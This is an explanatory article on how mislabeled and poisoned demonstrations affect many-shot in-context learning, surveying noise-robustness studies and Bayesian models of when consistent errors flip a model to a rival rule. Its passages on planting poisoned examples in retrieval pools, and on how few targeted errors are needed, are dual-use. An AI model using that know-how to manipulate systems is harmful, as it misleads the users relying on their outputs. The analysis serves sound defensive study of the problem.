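# Wrong and Poisoned Examples in Many-Shot Prompts

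## What a many-shot prompt is and how wrong examples enter it

A many-shot prompt is a request to a large language model that opens with dozens to thousands of worked examples and ends with the real question. Each example (a demonstration, or shot) pairs one input with its answer, such as a customer's message with the department that should handle it, or an English sentence with its translation. The model continues the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

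In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the method and compared three versions of it. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot adds a single demonstration, and few-shot adds as many as fit in the context window. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The zero-shot score measures how well a model does without examples, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether a set of examples helps.

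### From ten examples to thousands

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2020, GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 later took up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), and the experiments in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) used a Gemini model with a window of two million.

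The extra room helped most on tasks with many possible answers. BANKING77 sorts questions from bank customers into 77 categories, so ten examples cannot show each category even once. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared 10 demonstrations with 1,000 on BANKING77 and four other classification datasets. A version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token window gained 36.8 points of accuracy on average, and the largest gain in the study was 50.8 points. When few examples were available, putting them in the prompt also generally beat using them to fine-tune the same model with LoRA, a method that needs less compute than full fine-tuning.

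Adding more examples eventually stops improving results. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on BANKING77 leveled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, and that many-shot prompting helped little with translation. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models on zero to eight examples and found that the best number ranged from zero, for two of the models, to eight.

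Long context windows also changed how people choose examples. Bertsch and colleagues found that picking demonstrations similar to the question added 51.5 points on BANKING77 when the prompt held one demonstration, but only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tested several selection methods on 18 datasets and found that they beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in fewer than 15% of cases. The paper concludes that the hard part is now collecting enough examples to fill the window. This makes quality control harder, because someone who hand-picks five examples reads them but probably would not read 5,000.

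### What a wrong example looks like

The short prompt below begins with the instruction "Label each review positive, neutral or negative." The right-hand column is commentary and is not part of the prompt.

| Review | Answer given | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts two full days. | positive | Correct |
| The parcel came on Tuesday. | negative | Randomly wrong: the review is neutral |
| The screen cracked within a week. | positive | Flipped: negative has become positive |
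| Setup took five minutes and it just works. | (the model answers) | The real question |

A reader needs the rest of the prompt to tell that the third row is a flipped label and not another slip. If a longer version also marked other complaints as positive and some of the praise as negative, the wrong answers would all follow an alternative rule, which is to swap the two categories. Wrong demonstrations that all follow one alternative rule are consistent errors, and flipped labels are their simplest form. Scattered errors, such as a neutral review marked negative and a positive one marked neutral, follow no common rule, so they give the model nothing coherent to learn.

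Most experiments on noisy prompts use scattered errors. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) picked a fixed share of examples at random, called the noise rate, and replaced each label with one of the others, all equally likely. Scattered and consistent errors are harder to tell apart when there are only two categories, because every wrong label is then the opposite label. They differ only in whether anything predicts which inputs get the wrong label. For example, errors are scattered if they fall on reviews at random and consistent if they fall on every review about delivery.

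### Where wrong examples come from

Human annotators are the most familiar source of wrong examples. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten of the most common test sets for images, text and audio. Individual datasets can be much worse. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) ran two automatic checks over the dataset's 10,003 training examples and flagged more than 1,400 of them, or 14%. For example, one question about the status of a new card was labeled as being about a lost or stolen card. They had not verified the flags by hand, and human reviewers in the 2021 study confirmed only about half of the errors an algorithm had flagged, so the true rate may be much lower. Bertsch and colleagues and Upasani and colleagues both used this dataset in their many-shot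 experiments, so their supposedly correct prompts very likely contained dozens of wrong answers, and the largest may have contained hundreds.

Expert annotation also contains errors. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had specialists review examples that pair a plain-English question with a database query. They found that 52.8% of one collection, BIRD Mini-Dev, was wrong or ambiguous, as were 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in another. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev found 32.3%, so the figure depends partly on how thoroughly auditors check and what they count as an error. In one faulty query, the annotator had swapped latitude and longitude. Someone who misremembers the order will probably get it wrong every time, so an honest mistake can produce consistent errors.

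Some tasks may have no agreed right answer. Kang and colleagues point to hate-speech data, where annotators' judgements are subjective and the categories are ambiguous. They argue that prompts with around 1,000 demonstrations "unavoidably include noisy labels".

Models also write examples, usually because human-written ones have run short. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Gemini generated and scored 3,000 synthetic examples per task, and the researchers kept the better half. Adding these to the human examples raised performance. Used alone, they did worse than the human examples, scoring 0.611 against 0.650 on reasoning tasks, so filtering had not made them as good.

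Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a more recent benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored below the best single model. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first model's answers. Neither result shows that the mistakes follow one rule across questions, as consistent errors must, though shared misconceptions make that more likely.

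Wrong examples can also enter a prompt through retrieval. Many systems keep a pool of examples, such as past support tickets, and fetch the ones most similar to each new question. A wrong ticket then appears only in prompts for similar questions, whereas in a fixed set of examples it would appear in every prompt. Errors also cluster in certain categories. One of the two checks by Ying and Thomas flagged more examples in the card-arrival category than in any other, so the prompt used to answer a customer's question about a card delivery could contain a much higher share of wrong examples than the pool as a whole.

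Some pools of examples consist of an agent's own work. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, often with software tools, and it can save finished tasks to reread later as examples. If it saves a failure as a success, the mistake can reappear as a demonstration, and the next record may build on it. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 68.10% to 26.50% when retrieved demonstrations, drawn from problems with both successful and failed attempts, replaced random ones. This is poor evidence about wrong answers, because the figure covers only settings where demonstrations already did worse than plain step-by-step reasoning, and the paper attributes the result to the length of the context and distraction from the question.

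Finally, an outsider can plant errors on purpose. Anyone who can write to the pool, perhaps through a public dataset or a feedback form, can add or alter examples. A poisoned example is a demonstration that someone planted or altered to change the model's output. Because the definition depends on intent, a poisoned example can look like an ordinary mistake or even have a correct answer.

### Number against share

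Suppose 2% of the examples in a pool have wrong answers and a builder draws from the pool at random. The chance that a prompt with *n* examples contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That chance is 9.6% for five examples and passes 50% at 35. A 500-shot prompt contains 10 errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 24,000.

The expected share of wrong examples is 2% in both prompts, but the actual share varies much more in the short one. A 5-shot prompt is free of errors nine times in ten, and otherwise at least 20% of its examples are wrong. The 500-shot prompt will nearly always contain between 4 and 16 errors, a noise rate of 0.8% to 3.2%.

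A rate of 2% is modest by the standard of the audits. The same arithmetic with their figures gives:

| Share of wrong answers in the pool | Chance of at least one error in 5 examples | Average number of errors in 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (worked example) | 9.6% | 10 |
| 3.3% (average of ten test sets) | 15.4% | 16.5 |
| 14% (BANKING77, if every flag is right) | 53.0% | 70 |
| 52.8% (BIRD Mini-Dev, counting ambiguity) | 97.7% | 264 |

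How much a builder should worry about wrong examples depends on whether the harm grows with their number or with their share of the prompt. If it grows with their number, every extension of the prompt adds risk, ten errors among 500 examples are worse than one among five, and an attacker needs to plant only the same handful however long the prompt is. It would then make sense to keep prompts short or remove every error. If the harm grows with their share, correct examples dilute the wrong ones, so a longer prompt isn't riskier in itself, adding clean examples helps, and an attacker has to plant more as the prompt grows.

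Corrupting more of a fixed-length prompt raises both the number and the share of wrong examples, so it cannot show which of the two matters. The finding in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* that models largely tolerate noise rates below 25% therefore fits either explanation. Separating the two requires varying the prompt's length as well, but length also affects accuracy. In *AdapShot* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.41% with about 60 examples and 67.91% with a fixed 256, a drop the paper attributes to irrelevant context. A corrupted prompt should therefore be compared with a clean one, meaning the same prompt with every demonstration correct. Even a clean prompt may not be ideal. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every answer right, and accuracy still fell,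 especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

The answer may well differ between the three kinds of error. Scattered errors contradict one another as well as the correct majority, so dilution should work on them, and their share seems the better guide. Consistent errors all support the same rival rule, so a small share of them, such as ten in 500 examples, is less clearly harmless.

The overall share of wrong examples can be misleading when they are poisoned, because the attacker decides where the errors fall. Ten planted reviews make up 2% of a 500-shot prompt, but 100% of what it shows about a particular product if no other example mentions that product. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that long prompts help mainly because the model uses the demonstrations relevant to the question, rather than blending all of them into one general rule. If they are right, the noise rate among the examples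 most like the question is what matters, and a low average across the whole prompt would offer little protection.

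## Estimating the loss from scattered errors

An early experiment suggested that wrong labels barely matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models prompts with 16 examples each, first with correct labels and then with labels drawn at random from the task's categories. On up to 26 datasets, random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, and the models generally still did better with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

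A label drawn at random from *c* categories is correct 1/*c* of the time, so the noise rate averages 1 − 1/*c*, which is 50% for two categories and 75% for four. Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels directly, down to zero. On classification, MetaICL (a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from examples) kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations when every label was wrong. The exception was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, whose classification performance fell by nearly 10% but stayed above zero-shot. These results are weak evidence about scattered errors, because in a two-category task every label in an all-wrong prompt is flipped.

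Min and colleagues changed other parts of the prompt to find out how demonstrations help if correct answers matter so little. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. A wrong label from the right set still shows the model which answers are possible and how to format them. The model can then use what it learned in training to match inputs to answers.

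The average loss was small partly because the models were weak. Even with correct demonstrations, GPT-J and two other models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when they had to generate the label, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. Qiu and colleagues cite a later study, from 2023, in which Wei and colleagues changed the labels and found that larger models could infer the new mapping from the prompt. Models that can do this can also learn from wrong labels. The 2022 experiment led people to believe that labels hardly matter, but its results can't be used to set a safe limit on errors in a many-shot prompt for a current model.

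### Tolerance in longer prompts

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tested many-shot prompts directly. It replaced the answers in a share of the examples with answers from other randomly chosen examples, and compared the score with that of the clean prompt. Performance held up well when fewer than about 25% of the examples were altered, but declined notably above that. The decline was worse on hard tasks such as translating English into Bemba or Ewe, two languages with little training text.

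The paper attributes this to how well the model already knows the task. A model that knows it well can rely on its training when the examples are poor. Otherwise, it has to learn from the examples, including the wrong ones. The paper's scores with clean examples fit this explanation. On chrF, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a translation's character sequences match a reference, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.734 for French and 0.676 for German, but only 0.470 for Bemba and 0.419 for Ewe.

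The 25% figure is rough. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, but its description of the noise test refers only to long-context models in general and gives one threshold for every task. A newer model could tolerate more or less noise.

Swapping answers is also an artificial error. In classification, the new answer is sometimes correct. With seven equally common answers, swapping 25% of the examples' answers makes only about 21% of them wrong. In translation, a swap pairs a sentence with a fluent translation of something else entirely, whereas a human translator is more likely to get a word or a tense wrong. The test doesn't show whether these smaller mistakes would do less harm or be harder for the model to ignore.

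The same paper also reports results for Gemini's synthetic examples, which contain more natural errors. Without the filtering step, adding them to the human examples left the translation score almost unchanged, at 0.552 against 0.553, and raised the reasoning score from 0.650 to 0.666. With filtering, the scores rose to 0.571 and 0.696. Including the weaker examples therefore did no net harm compared with leaving out all the synthetic ones, but it made the gains smaller than they could have been. The paper doesn't report how many of the synthetic examples were wrong, so the noise rate is unknown.

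Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found a higher limit on much simpler tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item in a list. They used 15 examples and, by default, DeepSeek-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the examples (six of the 15) were wrong, then fell rapidly.

To explain the sudden fall, Jiang and colleagues looked at the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes the prompt. In the earlier layers, prompts for the same task produced increasingly similar states, as if the model were condensing the examples into a summary of the task. The later layers applied this summary to the question. For two tasks *t* and *u*, the researchers measured how well the states separated them with the ratio

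(*V*ₜ + *V*ᵤ) / 2*D*²

where *V* is the variance of the states within one task and *D* is the distance between the two tasks' average states. They added up this ratio over all pairs of tasks. A low value means that the states for each task cluster together, well away from the other tasks. Wrong examples raised the value in every layer. With less than 40% noise it still fell below 1 in the middle layers, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean that the tasks remained distinguishable. With more noise, the states for different tasks began to overlap and accuracy dropped.

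They also found that an error near the end of the prompt did more harm than one near the start, because correct examples that followed an error gradually weakened its effect. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, so putting doubtful examples first may not always help. Qiu and colleagues altered 28 of 32 examples so that they were still correct but less helpful, and varied the position of the four originals. Llama-2-7B did better with the originals at the end, next to the question (70.1% against 58.1%), while Llama-3.1-8B did better with them at the start (92.8% against 85.2%).

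### Free-text answers

The results so far mostly concern tasks with a short list of possible answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested tasks in which the model writes its own answer. They introduced related errors, which were wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote to be relevant to the question, and unrelated errors, which were answers taken from a different task. The table gives Llama-2-7B's scores with randomly chosen examples.

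| Dataset and task | Clean | 20% related errors | 60% related errors | 20% unrelated errors | 60% unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, general questions | 14.5 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| WebQ, general questions | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 56.5 | 53.9 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 26.2 |
| SciQ, science questions with a passage | 68.2 | 64.6 | 49.5 | 59.2 | 28.2 |
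| GeoQuery, database queries | 28.0 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 23.2 | 14.1 |
| NL2Bash, computer commands | 27.9 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 9.0 |

At a noise rate of 20%, the average score across the six datasets had already fallen by 6% with related errors and by 15% with unrelated ones, so staying under 25% noise did not prevent losses here. Other models also scored lower with 20% related errors. Mistral-7B lost about 4% of its clean score and OPT-6.7B lost 14%.

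Plausible mistakes, though harder for a human reviewer to spot, did less damage than absurd ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wrong but related answer still helps the model recognize the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that labels from the right set are useful even when attached to the wrong inputs. For code, related errors did very little damage even at a rate of 60%.

The loss also depended on how the system picked its examples. On GeoQuery, choosing the examples most similar to the question raised the clean score from 28.0 to 44.2. With 60% unrelated errors, the same method scored 10.0, below the 14.1 for random choice. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect in classification with GPT-Neo 2.7B. Errors barely lowered its accuracy when the examples were random, but lowered it significantly when the examples resembled the question, probably because the model copies answers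 from similar examples. In one of their illustrations, an example about the smallest unit of an organ had the wrong answer "Earth", and the model then gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of living things.

Results showing that classification tolerates errors in the examples probably come from prompts with randomly chosen examples, so they may not apply to a system that retrieves similar examples for each question.

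### Faulty reasoning with a correct answer

Many prompts show the working as well as the answer, because a model often does better on hard problems when it reasons step by step. The working can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted wrong steps into worked examples and left the questions and final answers correct. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8, and a typical inserted step was an ordinary base-10 sum that did not belong in the calculation.

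GPT-3.5 scored 7.2% on base-9 addition with no examples and 46.4% with three clean ones. Adding wrong steps to all three examples had a severe effect:

| Steps in each worked example | Accuracy with wrong steps | Accuracy with irrelevant but true steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 correct, none inserted | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 8 correct, 2 inserted | 23.2% | 39.3% |
| 8 correct, 4 inserted | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| 8 correct, 6 inserted | 6.0% | 26.6% |

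The last column shows that clutter accounts for part of the loss. Irrelevant steps lowered accuracy even though they were true statements, such as the names of the five oceans. Wrong steps lowered it much more, and six of them per example made the model less accurate than it was with no examples.

Wrong answers did less harm than wrong steps. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the three answers so that each was paired with the wrong question, accuracy fell only to 35.7%, compared with 6.0% for the prompt with wrong steps and correct final answers. Someone who checked only the final answers would therefore approve the more harmful prompt and reject the other.

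Many of the steps inserted in the base-9 task used base-10 arithmetic, so the errors were not purely scattered. The three examples partly agreed with one another, which may have made them more persuasive. Gemini Pro, which scored 88.0% with clean examples, lost 66.8 points with four wrong steps per example. Like GPT-3.5, it lost about three-quarters of its accuracy, even though it was much better at the task. Both models are now several generations old, and three examples are far fewer than a many-shot prompt contains, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But the experiment shows that a noise rate based on final answers can be zero while the examples teach a faulty method.

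### Whether more examples dilute the errors

If the share of scattered errors is what matters, adding correct examples should help. For example, adding 200 correct examples to a 400-shot prompt with 120 wrong answers would lower the noise rate from 30% to 20%, below the 25% mark.

Jiang and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They analyzed a simplified model with a single layer, in which the internal state at the question is an average over the question and the *K* examples before it. Its expected value with clean examples is

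*S*(*K*) = [*Q* + *K* × *C*] / (*K* + 1)

where *Q* is the contribution from the question alone and *C* is the average contribution from a correct example. As *K* grows, the examples outweigh the model's default behavior, and random variation between prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*K*.

If a share *r* of the examples is wrong, with an average contribution *W*, then *C* in the formula becomes (1 − *r*) × *C* + *r* × *W*. In a long prompt, the result depends almost entirely on *r* rather than on the number of errors. Scattered errors favor no particular rule and mostly weaken the correct signal, whereas consistent errors pull the model toward the rival rule. A real model has many layers and doesn't weigh all examples equally, so the formula is only a reason to expect dilution to work.

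Experiments give mixed support to the idea that the loss depends on the share of wrong examples. Consistent with it, Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered scores by a similar amount, mostly 0.8 to 1.6 points, whether the prompt had four examples or more. Gao and colleagues kept the noise rate fixed in text generation and found that eight examples generally did worse than two, even though eight did better when the examples were clean. At a noise rate of 20%, the chance that a prompt contains at least one error is 36% with two examples and 83% with eight. If a single misleading example is enough to spoil an answer, adding more examples at the same noise rate makes the results worse.

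In the base-9 experiment, the effect of adding examples depended on how many wrong steps each one contained. With two wrong steps in each, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 17.5% with one example to 25.6% with five. With six wrong steps in each, accuracy fell from 11.3% to 5.7% over the same range.

None of these three studies used more than a few dozen examples, and none added only correct ones, as a builder would try to do. But they suggest that dilution is safer for classification than for free-text answers, and that adding examples of the same quality as the old ones may not help.

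Dilution also uses up the context window. In a separate test, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* kept doubling the number of examples, repeating them once the dataset ran out. Performance generally began to fall when the examples filled more than 25% of the window, a figure that matches the noise threshold only by coincidence. A quarter of the window is about 500,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 250,000 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 32,000 for Llama 3.1. The drop was largest for writing very short news summaries, reasoning about dates and tracking objects as they changed hands.

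Repetition could have caused some of that drop, since the longest prompts contained many copies of the same examples. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating examples made little difference to accuracy on their letter and list tasks. This suggests that length was the main problem, although their prompts were far shorter. Most builders will have room to spare. The researchers got their best results with synthetic examples when those examples filled less than 3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's window. The limit is more likely to matter when each example is a long document or the model has a small window.

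### Correct examples that lower accuracy

A drop in accuracy after adding examples doesn't prove that any of them are wrong. Qiu and colleagues edited movie-review sentences to change their meaning and updated the labels to match, so every example was still correct. For instance, in a sentence that praised a film, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and the label from positive to negative. They then asked models to classify ordinary sentences, using prompts with 32 examples.

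When all 32 examples were edited, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B, not far above guessing. Qiu and colleagues think the models learned the reversals of meaning and applied them to sentences that had none. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, released in 2026, were almost unaffected, but the smaller versions lost some accuracy.

Losses were larger on harder tasks. On the hard part of ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled their order. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no examples and 85.9% with eight clean ones, so even unaltered examples did not help that model. Someone who compared an existing prompt only with the zero-shot score might blame labeling errors for a loss that correct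 examples had caused. Using the clean prompt as the baseline avoids this mistake.

A control in the same study comes close to testing scattered errors on 2026 models. Qiu and colleagues replaced example sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east." The only labels were positive and negative, and neither fits a neutral fact, so the model could learn nothing useful about sentiment from these examples. These examples lowered accuracy only mildly in the older models and had little or no visible effect on Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5.

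This result is encouraging, but the task was about as easy as possible. Sentiment classification is common in training data, and each prompt stated the task and the two allowed answers. The result shows that recent models can ignore useless examples on a task they can already do, but not how wrong examples would affect them on a task they have to learn from the prompt.

### Turning published results into an estimate

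These studies disagree largely because their tasks differ in how much the model needs the examples. A model can easily recognize sentiment labels and simple letter rules, so it can make up for bad examples. It depends more on the examples for base-9 addition and translation into Bemba. A builder can roughly estimate this dependence by comparing the zero-shot score with the clean many-shot score. A large gap means that the model is learning a lot from the examples and may learn from the wrong ones too. Many-shot classification may therefore tolerate errors less well than early studies claimed, because long prompts help most when there are dozens of categories, and several of the datasets in those studies had only two or three.

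The loss also depends on the form of the answer. A wrong category label is still one of the permitted answers, so it gives the model some useful information. A wrong free-text answer may give the model only words to copy, and wrong working can teach it a faulty method. For tasks with free-text answers or working, 25% is too generous a starting assumption.

The break-even noise rate is the rate at which a prompt does no better than zero-shot. It shows whether the prompt is still worth using, but not how much accuracy the errors have taken away. Linear interpolation between the GPT-3.5 results in Zhou and colleagues' reasoning experiment puts the break-even point for base-9 addition at about two wrong steps for every three correct ones. By then the model has lost more than 80% of the accuracy it had with clean examples, but it still does no worse than with no examples.

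On questions about family relationships, the clean examples raised accuracy only from 40.0% to 45.7%. Adding two wrong steps to five correct ones lowered it to 36.7%, so the break-even point was roughly one wrong step for every four correct ones. The errors lowered accuracy by fewer points than in base-9 addition, but the clean examples had also raised it by less. A prompt that adds little to the zero-shot score can therefore become harmful at a low noise rate, even if the model seems fairly robust.

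Average scores can hide serious failures. In the text-generation study, a 60% noise rate with related errors lowered the average score by 24%, but the loss on individual datasets ranged from 6% to 56%. Averages can also hide failures within a single dataset. Suppose a classifier handles 77 equally common categories, and a few wrong examples make it fail on every question in one of them. Its overall accuracy falls by at most 1.3 points, so it appears to tolerate the wrong examples well.

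Changes in both directions can also cancel out. If accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90% to 88%, the errors may have made 20 right answers wrong, or they may have made 70 right answers wrong and fixed 50 wrong ones. Distinguishing these cases requires a question-by-question comparison with the clean prompt.

The table below collects the published results. Most come from older models, and several come from prompts with only a few examples, so they are most useful for deciding which noise rates to test first.

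| Task type | Models and prompt | Noise tolerated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and multiple choice | Models up to GPT-3, 16 examples | Random labels usually cost 0 to 5 points; GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification with every label wrong | Min and colleagues |
| Mixed tasks with many examples | Long-context models from 2024 | Up to about 25% | *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* |
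| Translation into languages with little training text | Long-context models from 2024 | No separate limit given; larger losses than other tasks above 25% | *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* |
| Simple letter and list rules | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, 15 examples | Up to about 40% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Free-text answers and code | Llama-2-7B, a few examples | Below 20% on average; related errors in code cost little even at 60% | Gao and colleagues |
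| Step-by-step arithmetic with wrong steps but correct answers | GPT-3.5, three examples | None found; two wrong steps per example halved accuracy in base 9 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Sentiment, with meaningless examples in place of wrong ones | Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, 32 examples | Little or no visible loss at any share tested | Qiu and colleagues |

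## Recognising errors that teach a different rule

Consistent errors can teach the model a different task, as well as weaken the signal from the correct examples. If a prompt swaps the positive and negative labels throughout, a model that learns well from examples will make the same swap when it answers the real question.

The model's wrong answers show whether this has happened. The adoption rate is the share of them that follow the rule shown by the wrong demonstrations. If the rule changes all of *c* categories, a wrong answer chosen at random would match it 1/(*c* − 1) of the time, or 25% of the time with five categories. An adoption rate of 90% in a five-category task is strong evidence that the model has learned the rule. With two categories the measure is useless, because every wrong answer matches the rule. Accuracy well below 50% is the evidence in that case, because random guessing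 would give about 50%.

### The prompt as evidence for a task

One influential account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a preference among the tasks it knows from training, and each example shifts that preference toward the tasks that predict its answer well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work this out for two competing tasks. Applied to a right and a wrong rule, their starting point is

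log odds of the wrong rule = log prior odds + evidence from the examples

The prior odds are the odds of the wrong rule against the right one before the model has read any examples. For a familiar task such as sentiment, they heavily favor the right rule, so their logarithm is a large negative number. The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the labels are under the wrong rule than under the right one.

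If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier many-shot experiments found diminishing returns instead: the model's surprise at the *n*th example fell roughly as *A*/*n*^α, where *A* and α are constants. Adding up these terms from the first example to the *N*th gives about *A*/(1 − α) × *N*^(1 − α). Writing γ for the constant in front and *b* for the log prior odds, the formula becomes

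log odds of the wrong rule = *b* + γ × *N*^(1 − α)

When α is 0, the evidence adds up fully. When α is 0.5, it grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. The model switches rules when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

*N** = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1 − α))

The number of wrong examples needed to switch the model to the wrong rule depends heavily on α. Suppose, as an idealized case, that the prior favors the right rule 1,000 to 1 and the first consistently wrong example multiplies the odds of the wrong rule by 1.2. Then *b* is −ln 1,000, or −6.91, and γ is ln 1.2, or 0.182. If each later example adds as much evidence as the first, the model switches after about 38 examples. If the total evidence instead grows with the square root of *N*, the switch takes about 1,436 examples.

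The change is abrupt in either case. With full adding, the wrong rule has a probability of 3% after 19 examples, 50% after 38 and 97% after 57. A model that always gives its most likely answer would still be right after 30 examples, when the wrong rule has a probability of 19%, but wrong after 46, when that probability is 81%. Accuracy can therefore look perfect shortly before it collapses, even though the probabilities behind the answers have already started to change.

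A stronger prior delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. Raising the prior odds in favor of the right rule from 1,000:1 to 10,000:1 moves the switch from 38 examples to 51 with full adding, and from 1,436 to 2,552 with square-root growth.

### The scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law of the same kind for the probability that the model gives to the next answer in a run of examples from one task:

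expected probability = [ρ⁺ × (*P*⁺)^(*Kn* + 1) + ρ⁻ × (*P*⁻)^(*Kn* + 1)] / [ρ⁺ × (*P*⁺)^(*Kn*) + ρ⁻ × (*P*⁻)^(*Kn*)]

The terms are:

- *n*, the number of examples in the prompt
- *K*, the learning efficiency, a fitted number that sets how strongly each example counts
- ρ⁺, the prior probability of the task that the examples show, and ρ⁻, that of the competing tasks
- *P*⁺, the probability of the shown answers under that task, and *P*⁻, their probability under the competing tasks

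The ratio of the denominator's two terms gives the odds of the demonstrated task, (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (*P*⁺/*P*⁻)^(*Kn*). Each example multiplies these odds by the same factor, so this is the version in which evidence adds up fully. Suppose a flipped label has a probability of 0.9 under the flipped rule and 0.1 under the right one. With *K* at 1, each example multiplies the odds by 9, and four examples overturn a prior of 1,000 to 1. With *K* at about 0.083, the factor is 1.2, as in the worked example.

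Under the law, the expected probability levels off at *P*⁺, however many examples the prompt contains. If *P*⁺ is low for the flipped rule, a model can therefore settle on that rule and still apply it unreliably.

### Mixtures of right and wrong examples

Real prompts rarely consist of wrong examples alone. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a rule becomes less likely in proportion to the number of labels it fails to predict. If a share *r* of the examples follows the wrong rule and the rest follow the right one, the right rule fails on *rN* labels and the wrong rule on (1 − *r*)*N*. The difference leaves net evidence for the right rule of

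γ × (1 − 2*r*) × *N*^(1 − α)

This is positive when the noise rate is below one half, so more examples of the same quality help. Above one half it is negative, and adding more examples pushes the model further toward the wrong rule. The table applies this to the worked example.

| Share of examples that follow the wrong rule | Net evidence for the wrong rule, relative to a prompt where all do | Switch point if evidence adds up fully | Switch point if it grows with √*N* |
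|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 38 | 1,436 |
| 75% | 50% | 76 | 5,742 |
| 60% | 20% | 190 | 35,888 |
| 50% | 0 | None | None |
| 25% | −50% | None | None |

On this account, the share of wrong examples determines which rule the prompt favours, and the prompt's length determines how strongly. Ten consistent errors among 500 examples would then be nearly harmless, because the prompt would still provide 96% of the evidence that a clean one would.

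The same arithmetic explains why scattered errors are easier to outvote than errors that follow one rule. In a five-category task where 60% of the labels are wrong at random, any one rival rule that changes every category matches only about 15% of the labels, while the right rule matches 40%. If the wrong labels all followed the same rival rule, that rule would match 60% and outvote the right one. Real models lose accuracy to scattered errors long before 60% of the labels are wrong, so the formula describes which rule the model settles on better than it describes the model's accuracy.

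The mixture formula assumes that only two rules compete, that each label counts equally toward one or the other, and that diminishing returns depend only on the length of the prompt. It is also an extrapolation, because Bigelow and colleagues tested only prompts in which every example followed the same rule.

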